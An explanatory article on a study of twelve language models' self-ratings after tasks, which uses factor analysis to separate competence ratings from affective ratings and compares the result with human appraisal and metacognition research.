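# Affective and competence factors in language models' self-ratings, compared with human self-assessment

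## What models are asked to rate, and why two groups of ratings are expected

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can rate their own work. Suppose a user asks one to name the chemical element with atomic number 26 and then fill in a short form about the task. The model answers "iron" and gives seven ratings from 1 to 10: effort 1, understanding 10, ability 10, confidence 10, pleasantness 7, help towards its goals 7, effect on its self-esteem 6. These ratings are made up, but Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, gave this form to twelve models on 38 tasks, which ranged from recalling the periodic table to finding checkmate in one move.

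A self-rating is a number that a model or a person gives for some aspect of their own work or state. Engineers want self-ratings from models because nobody can check every answer. If a model's ratings drop when its answers are wrong, a program can hold back the doubtful answers or pass them to a human. Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University mainly had this use in mind. They also noticed that in many of the models the ratings fell into two groups, one about competence and one about feeling, and they likened this division to the way people assess themselves.

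### The seven ratings

| Rating | What the model rates | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 10 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Effort it spent on the task | Little effort | Extremely high effort | Competence |
| Understanding | How well it understood the problem | Not at all | Very well | Competence |
| Ability | Its ability to solve the task | Unable | Great ability | Competence |
| Confidence | Whether it solved the task correctly | Not confident at all | Absolutely confident | Competence |
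| Pleasantness | How pleasant the task was | Highly unpleasant | Highly pleasant | Affective |
| Goal | What the task did for its goals | Hindered them | Helped them | Affective |
| Self-esteem | What the task did to its self-esteem | Very negative effect | Extremely positive effect | Affective |

"Affective" is the psychologist's word for matters of feeling, mood and emotion. Here it describes the question and implies nothing about felt experience.

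Bhattacharyya and colleagues deliberately left "goals" and "self-esteem" undefined on the form because neither has a clear true value for a language model, and they wanted each model's default response. Confidence is the only rating with an obvious check, since a 10 on a wrong answer is a mistake, whereas a self-esteem rating of 6 has no right answer to compare it with.

The two groups also use different kinds of scales. The competence scales run from little or none to a great deal, while the affective scales run from bad to good, with a neutral point near the middle. A model that answered 5 or 6 whenever a scale had a neutral point would therefore treat the groups differently, whatever the questions were about.

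Effort differs from the other competence ratings because a high number is usually a bad sign. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reverse it when they use it to predict success, reasoning that hard tasks demand more effort and go wrong more often. Yet they also explain that they meant to ask about the effort the model chose to invest, since the effort the task demanded would merely measure difficulty. A student may well do better by choosing to work harder, but is probably struggling if the task requires the extra work. The question on the form is how much effort the model expended, which could mean either kind.

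### Why confidence alone was not enough

Earlier research on self-ratings in language models dealt largely with confidence, which researchers can measure in two ways. The first uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word as it writes, which show how probable its answer was. The second uses verbalized confidence, a rating that the model writes in words or numbers, such as "90%" or "9 out of 10".

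One advantage of stated confidence is that it works with commercial models whose makers do not release the probabilities. Another is that it concerns the meaning of an answer more than its wording. For example, a model may give "iron" and "Fe" a moderate probability each even when it is certain about the element.

Models overstate their confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports a test of small models on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. The models got between 16 and 29 percent of the questions right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their probabilities on the same questions. A lack of internal doubt therefore does not fully explain the overstatement. Some replies contained no usable confidence figure at all.

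Ratings can be too high and still be useful if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a model gave 95% when right and 85% when wrong, a user could learn to discount both. This doesn't work when nearly every answer gets the same rating. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage.

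These models are small, so it would be wrong to treat their figures as typical of the strongest ones. The twelve models tested by Bhattacharyya and colleagues include larger commercial systems, and their ratings are less bunched, with 37.3 percent of all confidence ratings at 10 out of 10. On the harder tasks, though, each model's average confidence (rescaled to 0–1) exceeded its accuracy, by about 20 to 63 percentage points.

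Training may be part of the cause. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) raises the possibility that post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, strengthens a tendency to sound sure. This is in slight tension with earlier findings that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can match accuracy better than the underlying probabilities do. Both may be true, since stated confidence can be the better measure of the two and still be much too high.

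Researchers have tried to fix the confidence question, for example by having the model reason step by step before it gives a number. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked questions taken from psychology.

### Appraisal: what is at stake, and what can be done

According to cognitive appraisal theory, people evaluate situations on several dimensions, such as pleasantness, effort and control, and these evaluations shape their emotions. An oral exam frightens one student and excites another because they evaluate it differently.

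A well-known version divides the evaluation into two parts, which Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues (1986) call primary and secondary appraisal in *Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter*. In primary appraisal, a person evaluates whether anything is at stake, such as whether an exam could harm or help their goals or self-esteem. In secondary appraisal, they evaluate what can be done about it, for instance whether the situation can change or whether more information is needed. Together, the two appraisals determine whether the person sees the exam as a threat or a challenge.

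The split between affective and competence ratings follows this distinction fairly closely. Goals and self-esteem are among the stakes that Folkman and colleagues list, and rating one's own ability is close to judging whether one can cope, although their coping questions concern the situation more than the person's skill. The theory also gives a reason to expect pleasantness and goals to go together. The 2025 review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes the idea that an emotion feels positive when an event advances something the person cares about and negative when it gets in the way.

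Other appraisal theorists divide appraisal more finely. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* sets out a model proposed by the psychologist Klaus Scherer, in which a person makes four checks in a fixed order: whether the event matters, what its consequences are, how well he or she can cope with them, and what the event means for self-image and social norms. The table of checks in *Cognitive Appraisal Theory*, an open textbook chapter from Penn State, puts pleasantness under the first check and helpfulness to one's goals under the second. Self-esteem fits best under the fourth. The three affective ratings therefore belong to three different checks, so Scherer's model gives no strong reason to expect them to form one group. Bhattacharyya and colleagues nonetheless cite Scherer as a source for their two clusters.

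### Metacognition: judging one's own thinking

The competence ratings have a second origin in research on metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, including judging whether an answer is right. In an example from Koriat (2006), people monitor their thinking when they notice that they have not understood a text, and regulate it when they go back and read the text again.

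*The role of metacognitive experiences in the learning process* (Efklides, 2009) lists the forms that monitoring takes while someone works on a task. These include estimates, such as how much effort the task took or whether the solution is correct, and feelings of difficulty, confidence and satisfaction. Effort and confidence are both on this list, and Koriat's reader monitors understanding.

But Efklides treats metacognitive feelings as both affective and cognitive, and she describes how one leads to the next. When work on a problem stalls, the person has an unpleasant feeling of difficulty, which signals a need for more effort. That feeling, together with the estimate of correctness, influences confidence. Confidence is related to satisfaction, though a perfectionist can be sure of an answer and still be dissatisfied with it.

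If this is right, a person's ratings of effort, confidence and pleasantness should be related, and two groups of ratings, if they appear at all, should overlap a good deal. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite Efklides's *Metacognition and affect* (2006) in support of separate competence and affective clusters. But Efklides emphasizes the affective character of metacognitive experiences, so the paper is weak support for a clean separation.

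### What it means for ratings to form a group

Suppose restaurant guests rate the food's flavour and freshness, the waiter's politeness and the length of the wait. Guests who rate flavour highly tend to rate freshness highly too, and those who find the waiter polite tend to report short waits. Two variables that nobody rated, the quality of the kitchen and the quality of the service, can explain this pattern. A factor is an unobserved variable like these, posited to explain why several ratings vary together. A loading is the strength and sign of the link between one rating and one factor. Flavour would have a high loading on the kitchen factor and a loading near zero on service, while the length of the wait would have a negative loading on service. Ratings of effort should likewise have a negative loading on a competence factor.

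Questions written to measure one theoretical concept do not always form one factor. Folkman and colleagues wrote thirteen questions to measure primary appraisal, or what is at stake in a stressful event, and analysed 750 sets of answers from 150 people. They found two factors, one for threats to self-esteem and one for threats to a loved one's well-being. "Appearing incompetent" belonged to the self-esteem factor, but four questions belonged to neither factor, including one about failing to reach an important goal at work. The study concerned stressful events in daily life, so it is weak evidence about how anyone would rate a puzzle.

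### The claimed resemblance to people

In a passage on future research, Bhattacharyya and colleagues write that their structure, and the split between affective and competence factors in particular, "closely mirrors patterns documented in human self-assessment research". They collected no ratings from people, and they list the lack of a human baseline as a limitation. They say they are agnostic about what produces the models' ratings, and they call for a study in which people and models do the same tasks and fill in the same form, partly because it could help distinguish real metacognitive structure from something the models picked up from their training data. For now, the comparison with people rests on published psychology, and the appraisal and metacognition literature contains more than one account of how such ratings should group.

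The claim raises three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Whether the ratings form two groups depends on how they correlate, which factor analysis can test for a given set of models and tasks. The result may differ from one model to another.

*Do the groups measure anything in the model?* A competence factor might reflect some internal signal of how likely the answer is to be right. It might also reflect a habit learned from text, since people who write that a problem was easy also tend to write that they are sure of the answer. To tell these apart, researchers have to compare the ratings with the model's errors and look at its internal workings. The number of factors in the ratings does not show whether a model feels anything. A short program could produce seven ratings with two clean factors by drawing one random number for "competence" and another for "pleasantness" and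 adding some noise, and nobody would think the program enjoyed anything.

Testing whether models' self-ratings have the same structure as people's requires ratings from people, and the two sets of data have to be of the same kind. Folkman and colleagues describe a study of daily events and mood that shows why. When the researcher compared people with each other over two weeks, those with more pleasant or unpleasant events did not differ reliably in mood. When he followed each person from day to day, mood varied closely with events. A comparison of models with people can likewise follow one respondent across many tasks or compare many respondents with each other, and the two methods can give different answers about which ratings go together.

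## How factor analysis separates two kinds of rating

Exploratory factor analysis (EFA) infers factors from the correlations between ratings, without the researcher specifying which rating belongs to which factor. If the competence and affective ratings still fall on separate factors, the division exists in the data as well as in the theory. But the result also depends on how the researcher chooses the number of factors, how the questions are worded, and what each row of the data represents.

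### From ratings to eigenvalues

The analysis starts with a table for each model, in which Bhattacharyya and colleagues pooled all 38 tasks. Each row is one question that the model answered, such as one chess position, and each column is one of the seven ratings. With eight domains, two levels of difficulty and an average of 400 questions for each combination, a model has about 6,400 rows.

The next step is to correlate every column with every other. The hypothetical correlations below leave out confidence so that each group has three ratings, and reverse effort (a 9 becomes a 2) so that a high number is always a good sign.

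| | Effort (reversed) | Understanding | Ability | Pleasantness | Goal | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (reversed) | 1 | .6 | .6 | .2 | .2 | .2 |
| Understanding | .6 | 1 | .6 | .2 | .2 | .2 |
| Ability | .6 | .6 | 1 | .2 | .2 | .2 |
| Pleasantness | .2 | .2 | .2 | 1 | .6 | .6 |
| Goal | .2 | .2 | .2 | .6 | 1 | .6 |
| Self-esteem | .2 | .2 | .2 | .6 | .6 | 1 |

The two groups are easy to see in this matrix, but real correlations are less regular, so researchers summarize them with eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest variance that a weighted sum of the six ratings can have when each rating is rescaled to a variance of 1 and the squared weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the greatest variance here. Each rating correlates 1 with itself, .6 with two others and .2 with the remaining three, so the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 2(.6) + 3(.2) = 2.8.

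The second eigenvalue is the largest variance of a weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first sum. Positive weights for competence and negative weights for affect give 1 + 2(.6) − 3(.2) = 1.6. The other four eigenvalues are .4 each and come from differences within a group, such as ability minus understanding. The eigenvalues always add up to the number of ratings, here six.

### How many factors to keep

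If the ratings were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1. An old rule, the Kaiser criterion, therefore keeps one factor for each eigenvalue above 1. Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An empirical Kaiser criterion*, explain that this rule is often wrong because some unrelated ratings correlate by chance in a limited sample, which pushes about half of the eigenvalues above 1.

*A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis* (Horn, 1965) proposed a comparison with random data, now known as parallel analysis. A computer generates many tables of the same size as the real one, with unrelated columns, and calculates their eigenvalues. The researcher compares the largest real eigenvalue with the largest from each random table, the second with the second, and so on, and stops at the first real eigenvalue that fails. To pass, an eigenvalue usually has to exceed 95 percent of its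 random counterparts.

This threshold depends on the size of the table. For J unrelated ratings and n rows, the largest eigenvalue should be about (1 + √(J/n))². That is 1.55 for six ratings and 100 rows, but only 1.06 for 6,400 rows. In the example, 2.8 and 1.6 pass and .4 does not, so parallel analysis keeps two factors. With thousands of rows, the test is nearly the same as checking whether an eigenvalue is above 1.

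### Loadings and rotation

The factor model describes the ratings of one question as

x = Λf + ε

where x is the list of six ratings, f contains the values of the two factors for that question, and Λ (lambda) is a table of loadings with six rows and two columns. The last term, ε (epsilon), is whatever the factors leave unexplained in each rating. If these leftovers are unrelated to the factors and to each other, the correlations between the ratings should be

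R = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Φ (phi) contains the factor correlation, Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped, and Ψ (psi) has the unexplained variance of each rating on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any two ratings, the formula multiplies their loadings, and if the ratings are on different factors, it also multiplies by the factor correlation.

Extraction means finding loadings that reproduce the observed correlations as closely as possible. More than one set of loadings can do this equally well, and all three solutions below fit the example perfectly.

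| Solution | Loadings of competence ratings on factors 1 and 2 | Loadings of affective ratings on factors 1 and 2 | Factor correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | .63 and .45 | .63 and −.45 | 0 |
| Rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated | .76 and .13 | .13 and .76 | 0 |
| Oblique rotation | .77 and 0 | 0 and .77 | .33 |

Moving from one solution to another is called rotation, because it amounts to turning the axes of a graph while the points stay where they are. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used oblimin, an oblique rotation, which means it allows the factors to correlate. In its most common form, oblimin multiplies each rating's squared loadings on the two factors and minimizes the sum of these products across ratings. The product is zero when a rating loads on only one factor, as all six do in the bottom row.

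This row fits the correlations. The exact loading is the square root of .6, so two competence ratings should correlate .6, and a competence rating and an affective one should correlate .6 × .33 = .2. The factors explain .6 of each rating's variance. If effort were not reverse-scored, its loading would be −.77.

Before rotation, the same data show a general factor, on which all the ratings load, and a second factor that contrasts competence with affect. No statistical test can determine whether this description or the oblique one is right, because both imply the same correlations. Researchers usually prefer the oblique solution because it is easier to read. The analysis produces only columns of numbers, so researchers choose a name such as "affective" for each factor by looking at which ratings load on it.

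### When two factors look like one

Suppose the correlation between the groups rises from .2 to .5, while the ratings within each group still correlate at .6. The eigenvalues become 3.7, .7 and four of .4, so parallel analysis now keeps only one factor. The data still come from two factors, which correlate at .83, and the loadings are still .77.

| Correlation between the groups | Factor correlation | Largest eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Factors behind the data | Factors kept |
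|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2 | 2 |
| .2 | .33 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| .4 | .67 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2 | Borderline |
| .5 | .83 | 3.7 | .7 | 2 | 1 |
| .6 | 1 | 4.0 | .4 | 1 | 1 |

Braeken and van Assen derive the correlation between factors above which the second eigenvalue falls below 1, however high the loadings are. This threshold is .5 with two ratings per factor, .667 with three, and .75 with four.

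When a model's ratings "collapse" into one factor, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues put it for some of their models, there are at least two possible explanations. The model may not distinguish competence from affect, or it may distinguish them but rate both high or both low on mostly the same questions. The number of factors alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and neither does a quick check of how well one factor fits. In the case where the two factors correlate at .83, a single factor with loadings of about .73 predicts a correlation of .54 between every pair of ratings, and this is always within .06 of the actual correlation.

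The problem with parallel analysis is that it compares the second eigenvalue with data that have no factors. The largest eigenvalue already accounts for 3.7 of the total of 6, which leaves 2.3 for the other five, or an average of .46. A second eigenvalue of .7 looks large against that average. Braeken and van Assen based a rule on this reasoning and tested it in simulations. In one test, with three factors that correlated .5, three ratings per factor, and 500 rows, parallel analysis found the right number of factors in 17 percent of the samples and their rule did so in 97 percent.

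Even so, their rule would keep one factor in the example above, because it also requires the eigenvalue of every factor it keeps to exceed 1. They added that requirement to guard against trivial factors, such as one caused by two similarly worded questions. Without it, the rule kept 14 factors in one of their illustrations instead of the correct four.

Different versions of parallel analysis can also keep different numbers of factors. Horn's original uses the correlation matrix with ones on the diagonal. *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* describes an alternative that replaces the ones with estimates of how much variance each rating shares with the rest. That share is .6 in the example, so every eigenvalue drops by .4 and the second becomes .3. In a large random table the ratings share almost nothing and the threshold is close to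 zero, so this version would keep both factors. It isn't better in general, though, since the same paper cites a simulation study in which Horn's original was more accurate. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite Horn but do not say which version they used.

Researchers sometimes overrule parallel analysis when they have a theory. *Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5* evaluates an Arabic version of a short questionnaire about five personality traits. Parallel analysis supported only four factors, because the fifth eigenvalue was 1.09, above 1 but below the threshold of 1.33 set by random data. The researchers extracted five factors anyway, because the theory had five and the five-factor model fit acceptably on one measure in a separate test. This is defensible, but it makes the number of factors partly an assumption.

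For a language model, it is more informative to fit both a one-factor and a two-factor solution and report the correlation between the two factors. A correlation of .83 means that the factors share about 69 percent of their variance. They are nearly one factor for the purpose of predicting errors, but the difference between them matters when studying whether the model treats the two kinds of question differently.

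### Pooling tasks

Bhattacharyya and colleagues' rows come from 38 tasks, and two ratings can correlate across these rows for different reasons. A model may rate both ability and pleasantness higher on the chess positions it finds easier. Or it may rate both high for every fable and low for every chess position, without distinguishing between positions.

Jak and Jorgensen (2017), in *Relating Measurement Invariance, Cross-Level Invariance, and Multilevel Reliability*, set out the arithmetic for data that come in clusters, such as pupils in classes. Applied to questions in tasks, it is

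total covariance = within-task covariance + between-task covariance

The covariance between ratings, which is their correlation before each is rescaled to a variance of 1, can be split into two parts. The between-task part comes from each task's average ratings, and the within-task part comes from how far the ratings on single questions differ from their task's averages. Each part can have its own factors, and Jak and Jorgensen note that the two factor structures can be completely different.

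Pooling can therefore produce factors that do not exist in any single task. Suppose the six ratings are uncorrelated within every task, and half of each rating's variance comes from differences between task averages. Suppose these averages correlate .8 within the competence and affective groups and .2 between them. The pooled correlations are then half as large, .4 and .1. The eigenvalues are 2.1, 1.5 and four of .6, so parallel analysis keeps two factors, both with clean loadings of .63. A model could produce this result if its ratings reflected fixed assumptions about how hard and how pleasant each kind of task is, and not how it did on any particular question.

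Such factors describe real differences in the model's ratings across kinds of task, which may be what a researcher wants to know. But they are poor evidence that the model monitors its own work.

The within-person and between-person correlations, which a single pooled table would blend, can even have opposite signs. In *Momentarily narcissistic?*, people repeatedly rated their momentary feelings of grandiosity and vulnerability. When a person felt more grandiose than usual, they tended to feel less vulnerable (factor correlation −.32). Yet people who felt more grandiose on average also felt slightly more vulnerable on average (correlation .26).

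A simple remedy is to subtract each task's average from its ratings before calculating the correlations. *Dimensionality and factorial invariance of religiosity among Christians and the religiously unaffiliated* describes a similar correction for surveys that cover many countries. The researchers calculated correlations within each group and then averaged them, giving larger groups more weight. One can also analyse the task averages and the deviations from them together, with separate loadings for each.

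### Models and people as rows

A row can also stand for a whole model or a person. A researcher could average each model's ratings and correlate them across models to see whether the models that claim high ability also report finding tasks pleasant. Twelve models would be too few for this, because by the formula given earlier, seven unrelated ratings and twelve rows produce a largest eigenvalue of around 3.1 out of 7 by chance.

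It isn't obvious whether a language model should count as one respondent or many. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask whether GPT-4 is an individual whose answers vary somewhat, or a population in which each reply comes from a new member. Earlier researchers had treated models both ways. Some told the model to play a different character each time and counted the characters as separate people. This creates the variation that factor analysis needs, but the analysis then describes the characters rather than the model.

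Most human studies have one row of data per person, so their factors describe how ratings vary together across people. The same factors describe how ratings go together within each person's mind only under strict conditions. The psychologist Peter Molenaar made this point in 2004 using ergodicity, a concept from thermodynamics. A process is ergodic if following one person over time gives the same averages, variances and correlations as measuring many people once. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* that the process must be stable over time and the same in everyone. Learning violates the first condition, and ordinary differences between people violate the second, even if only their long-term averages differ.

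Hamaker and Schuurman give an example about schoolchildren that bears on the effort rating. When they feel more in control of their schoolwork, some children then put in more effort, while others relax and put in less. Effort and a sense of competence would correlate positively in the first kind of child and negatively in the second, and a single correlation for the whole class might describe neither.

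Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, studied the problem in mental abilities. They had 101 young adults do nine speed and memory tasks on about 100 days each. People who did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, which is the general factor of intelligence. This factor was much weaker in each person's day-to-day variation, and the factor structure also differed from person to person.

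This difference mattered when Schmiedek and colleagues tried to predict a person's score on one task from that person's other scores on the same day. After they removed gradual improvement from practice, predictions based on correlations between people were no better than the person's own average for nearly all the tasks.

This study measured performance, so it doesn't show how self-ratings behave, but it does show that the two kinds of structure can't be assumed to be interchangeable. One model's ratings on many questions are most like one person's ratings on many questions, and such data exist for people. In *A multilevel factor analysis of the short form*, for instance, each participant rated several personal memories on the same seven questions, and the researchers separated differences between people from differences between one person's memories.

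### Scales, wording and too few ratings

Seven ratings are few for two factors. Braeken and van Assen treat three ratings as the minimum for a usable factor, and the affective group has exactly three. If a model gives the same self-esteem rating every time, that rating cannot correlate with the others, which leaves only pleasantness and goals to define the factor.

Ratings that bunch near one end of the scale can also distort the groups that factor analysis finds. Suppose a model rates its ability 10 on 90 percent of questions and 9 on the rest, and rates pleasantness 10 on half the questions and 9 on the other half. Even if a single variable drives both ratings, their correlation cannot exceed .33. Ratings with similar distributions can correlate more highly, so groups may form because of where the ratings fall on the scale. This could happen if a model puts its competence ratings near the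 top and its affective ratings near the middle.

Polychoric correlations partly solve this problem. They treat each rating as a rough reading of a continuous variable and estimate the correlations between those variables. According to *Determining the Number of Attributes in Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling*, they work better than ordinary correlations when ratings are lopsided, provided that the random tables in the parallel analysis are equally lopsided. Nothing helps when the answers barely vary, as Sühr and colleagues found when they gave models a personality questionnaire without assigning characters or fixing the first answer. They could not run a factor analysis on the results.

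Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoided correlations when they checked whether ratings stayed the same under a different prompt, because ratings within a single task can cluster at one end of the scale and produce many ties. But their factor analysis relies on correlations. If ratings hardly vary within tasks, most of the variation in the pooled table must come from differences between tasks, and the factors will mainly reflect those differences.

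Reversed questions expose careless answering. A respondent who agrees with both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" is not describing a personality, and Sühr and colleagues found that language models often do this. Effort is the only reversed rating of the seven on the form. If a model gave higher numbers for every rating on some questions and lower numbers for every rating on others, effort would rise with ability, and its loading would have the wrong sign. One reversed rating can reveal this habit, but measuring it or correcting for it would take more.

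A method factor comes from how questions are asked rather than what they are about. Similar wording or a shared answer scale can cause one. The seven-question form is vulnerable to method factors because its competence and affective ratings use different kinds of scale.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote a second version of the form, in which all seven answers run from "not at all" to "completely", but they used it to check how well the ratings agreed with the original ones. Running the factor analysis on that version would be a fairly direct test of whether the scales are responsible for the separate factor. If pleasantness, goals and self-esteem still formed their own factor, the type of scale could not be the reason.

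### Comparing two structures

Researchers often compare factors from two groups with Tucker's congruence coefficient. If a and b are the loadings of the same rating in the two groups, it is

c = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

where Σ means adding up over all the ratings. The coefficient is 1 if the loadings are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, the competence factor in the oblique solution has a congruence of .71 with the general factor from before rotation. If effort had the wrong sign in one group, two otherwise identical competence factors with three ratings each would have a congruence of only .33.

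*A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* lists proposed cut-offs from .80 to .95 for deciding that two factors match, and describes them as mostly rules of thumb. Significance tests help little, because they often give a positive result for factors known to differ. The coefficient also ignores the correlation between factors. The data sets with factor correlations of .33 and .83 have identical loadings and therefore perfect congruence, even though parallel analysis keeps two factors for the first and one for the second.

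Measurement invariance is a stricter standard, which requires a questionnaire to relate to its factors in the same way in two groups. Researchers test it in steps, and Jak and Jorgensen describe three. Configural invariance requires the same ratings to load on the same factors. Weak invariance also requires the loadings to be equal. Strong invariance also requires equal intercepts, so respondents at the same level of a factor give the same ratings on average, whichever group they belong to.

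Jak and Jorgensen illustrate the last step with a mathematics test. A wordy problem may be easier for girls than for boys of equal mathematical ability, because girls on average read better. Even if the problem has the same loading in both groups, it can make a comparison of their averages misleading. Likewise, if a model tends to rate pleasantness two points higher than a person would at the same level of the affective factor, a researcher can't conclude from the raw ratings that the model finds tasks more pleasant. A researcher needs at least configural invariance to say that models' ratings have the same structure as people's, and weak invariance to say that each rating also has the same loading.

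Sühr and colleagues point out that measurement invariance is defined for a population whose members all have the trait being measured, which complicates applying it to language models. Psychologists comparing a questionnaire's results in Boston and San Francisco can assume that people in both cities have personalities, but whether a language model has one is in dispute.

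## The study that found two factors in models' task ratings

Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study, published in May 2026, is mostly about which ratings predict mistakes. A short appendix uses factor analysis to show that the ratings are more than noise. The competence and affective ratings formed two clear factors in five of the twelve models, while all seven ratings formed a single factor in five others.

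### Twelve models and 38 tasks

Three of the models are commercial: GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The other nine are open models, which anyone can download and run. The largest are DeepSeek V3.2 and LLaMA 3.3 70B, where "70B" means 70 billion parameters. Four are Qwen 3 models, with an instruct and a reasoning version at both 30B and 4B. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, while an instruct model normally answers straight away. The remaining three are GPT-OSS 20B, Phi 4 14B and LLaMA 3.2 3B.

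The tasks cover eight domains. The standard tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, and the hard tasks come from newer tests that the models often failed.

| Domain | Example of a standard task | Example of a hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Describing what a line of code does | Competitive programming problems |
| Mathematics | Finding checkmate in one move | Mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam |
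| Science | Choosing the formula for a physics problem | Physics, chemistry and biology questions from the same exam |
| Multilingual reasoning | Matching a Swedish proverb to a German one | Exam questions in languages such as Zulu and Wolof |
| Understanding the world | Judging which of two events caused the other | Harder questions about cause and effect |
| Understanding humans | Predicting what someone will want to do next | Inferring what characters in a story believe |
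| Known failures of models | Unscrambling letters into a word | Factual questions that often lead models to invent answers |
| Language | Writing a press headline for a physics paper | Questions about very long sets of documents |

The number of questions per task varies widely. A reading comprehension task has 32, while three of the hard tasks (mathematics, cause and effect, and factual questions) have 500 each and together make up roughly a quarter of the data. Because the factor analysis pools all the questions, these three tasks influence a model's factors much more than the reading comprehension task does.

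### How the models gave their ratings

Each prompt contained the task and all the rating questions, so the model had the questions before it wrote its answer. It gave its answer and then its ratings in a single structured reply, without being told whether the answer was right.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues worded the questions in everyday language. They asked "how much effort did you expend" and "how pleasant was it to solve the task?" They also asked whether solving the task did "hinder or help you achieve your goals or aims". They measured confidence by asking the model to rate how sure it was "that you solved the task correctly".

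The researchers randomized the order of the first six ratings and always put confidence last, so that it couldn't influence the others. The other ratings could still influence confidence, because what a language model has already written can affect what it writes next. For example, a model that has just given itself a 9 for ability may be more likely to give a 9 for confidence too.

The prompt also included an open-ended request to "describe what you feel while solving the provided task". In the published reply format, this description comes after the answer and before all seven numbers. A model that has just written that it enjoyed a puzzle might then give high ratings for both pleasantness and self-esteem because those ratings fit what it wrote. Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected these descriptions but did not analyse them.

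### Which models had two factors

Bhattacharyya and colleagues analysed each model separately, using parallel analysis to choose the number of factors. They show the loadings as heatmaps and describe the pattern in words.

| Model | Factors | Effort runs opposite to the other competence ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | 2 | Yes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | Yes |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 2 | Yes |
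| Qwen 3 30B, instruct | 2 | Yes |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 1 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1 | Yes |
| Qwen 3 4B, instruct | 1 | No |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 1 | No |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 1 | No |

In the two-factor models, effort, understanding, ability and confidence loaded on one factor, and pleasantness, goals and self-esteem loaded strongly on the other. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had expected this grouping from theory. They write that two factors emerged in "most models", but that can be at most seven of the twelve, because five had only one factor.

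The researchers do not say in the text which group Gemini or Phi belongs to. Another result suggests that Gemini's self-esteem ratings were too uniform to help define a factor. To compare ratings with accuracy, the researchers rescaled each model's ratings so that its lowest became 0 and its highest became 1. On the standard tasks, Gemini's rescaled self-esteem ratings typically differed from its accuracy by about .84. A model that gets most standard questions right can have a gap this large only if nearly all its self-esteem ratings were close to its lowest.

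### Size is only part of the explanation

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that larger and more powerful models separate competence from affect more finely. All three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had one factor, which fits this conclusion. But the two versions of Qwen 3 30B have the same developer and size, and only the instruct version had two factors, so something in their training must also matter. The other Qwen version and GPT-OSS 20B are both reasoning models, so reasoning might merge the factors in mid-sized models, although two examples are too few to tell.

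The two kinds of model differ in how their average ratings for each task relate to accuracy. Across the standard tasks, the reasoning version of Qwen 30B gave higher ratings for confidence (correlation .70), pleasantness (.56), goals (.42) and self-esteem (.57) on tasks where it was more accurate. GPT's confidence ratings also rose with accuracy (.52), but its affective ratings were almost unrelated to it (−.03 to .10). Claude is in between, since it had two factors but still rated tasks as somewhat more pleasant when it did better on them (.36).

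A model's ratings may show only one factor without the model being confused. Efklides's account of metacognitive feelings predicts a good deal of overlap in people too, and parallel analysis can count two highly correlated factors as one.

The change in effort's sign is harder to defend. In the three smallest models, high effort went with high ability and confidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that these models may not use the scales in a psychologically sensible way. A model might, for example, rate everything high on some questions and low on others.

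Other research makes this plausible. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models. On the personality questionnaire, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, whatever the question, explained 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent among people. Five models gave the same number to every question. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that every model tested distinguished ordinary from reversed questions less sharply than people do.

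But a fixed tendency to answer high would not change the sign of effort, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the correlations. The tendency would have to vary from one question to the next, and Meyer and colleagues' result doesn't show whether it does, because they compared whole models. They also found that the tendency was only slightly weaker in larger open models, with correlations between −.14 and −.25, so it would not by itself explain why effort changed sign only in the smallest models.

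The task averages suggest that the change of sign has more than one cause. On standard tasks where LLaMA 3B was more accurate, it gave lower effort ratings, as expected, but also lower self-esteem ratings, so the two ratings may have risen together from task to task. The reasoning version of Qwen 4B followed the expected pattern. On tasks where it was more accurate, its effort ratings were lower and its other ratings tended to be higher, so its positive effort loading more likely comes from differences between questions within the same task.

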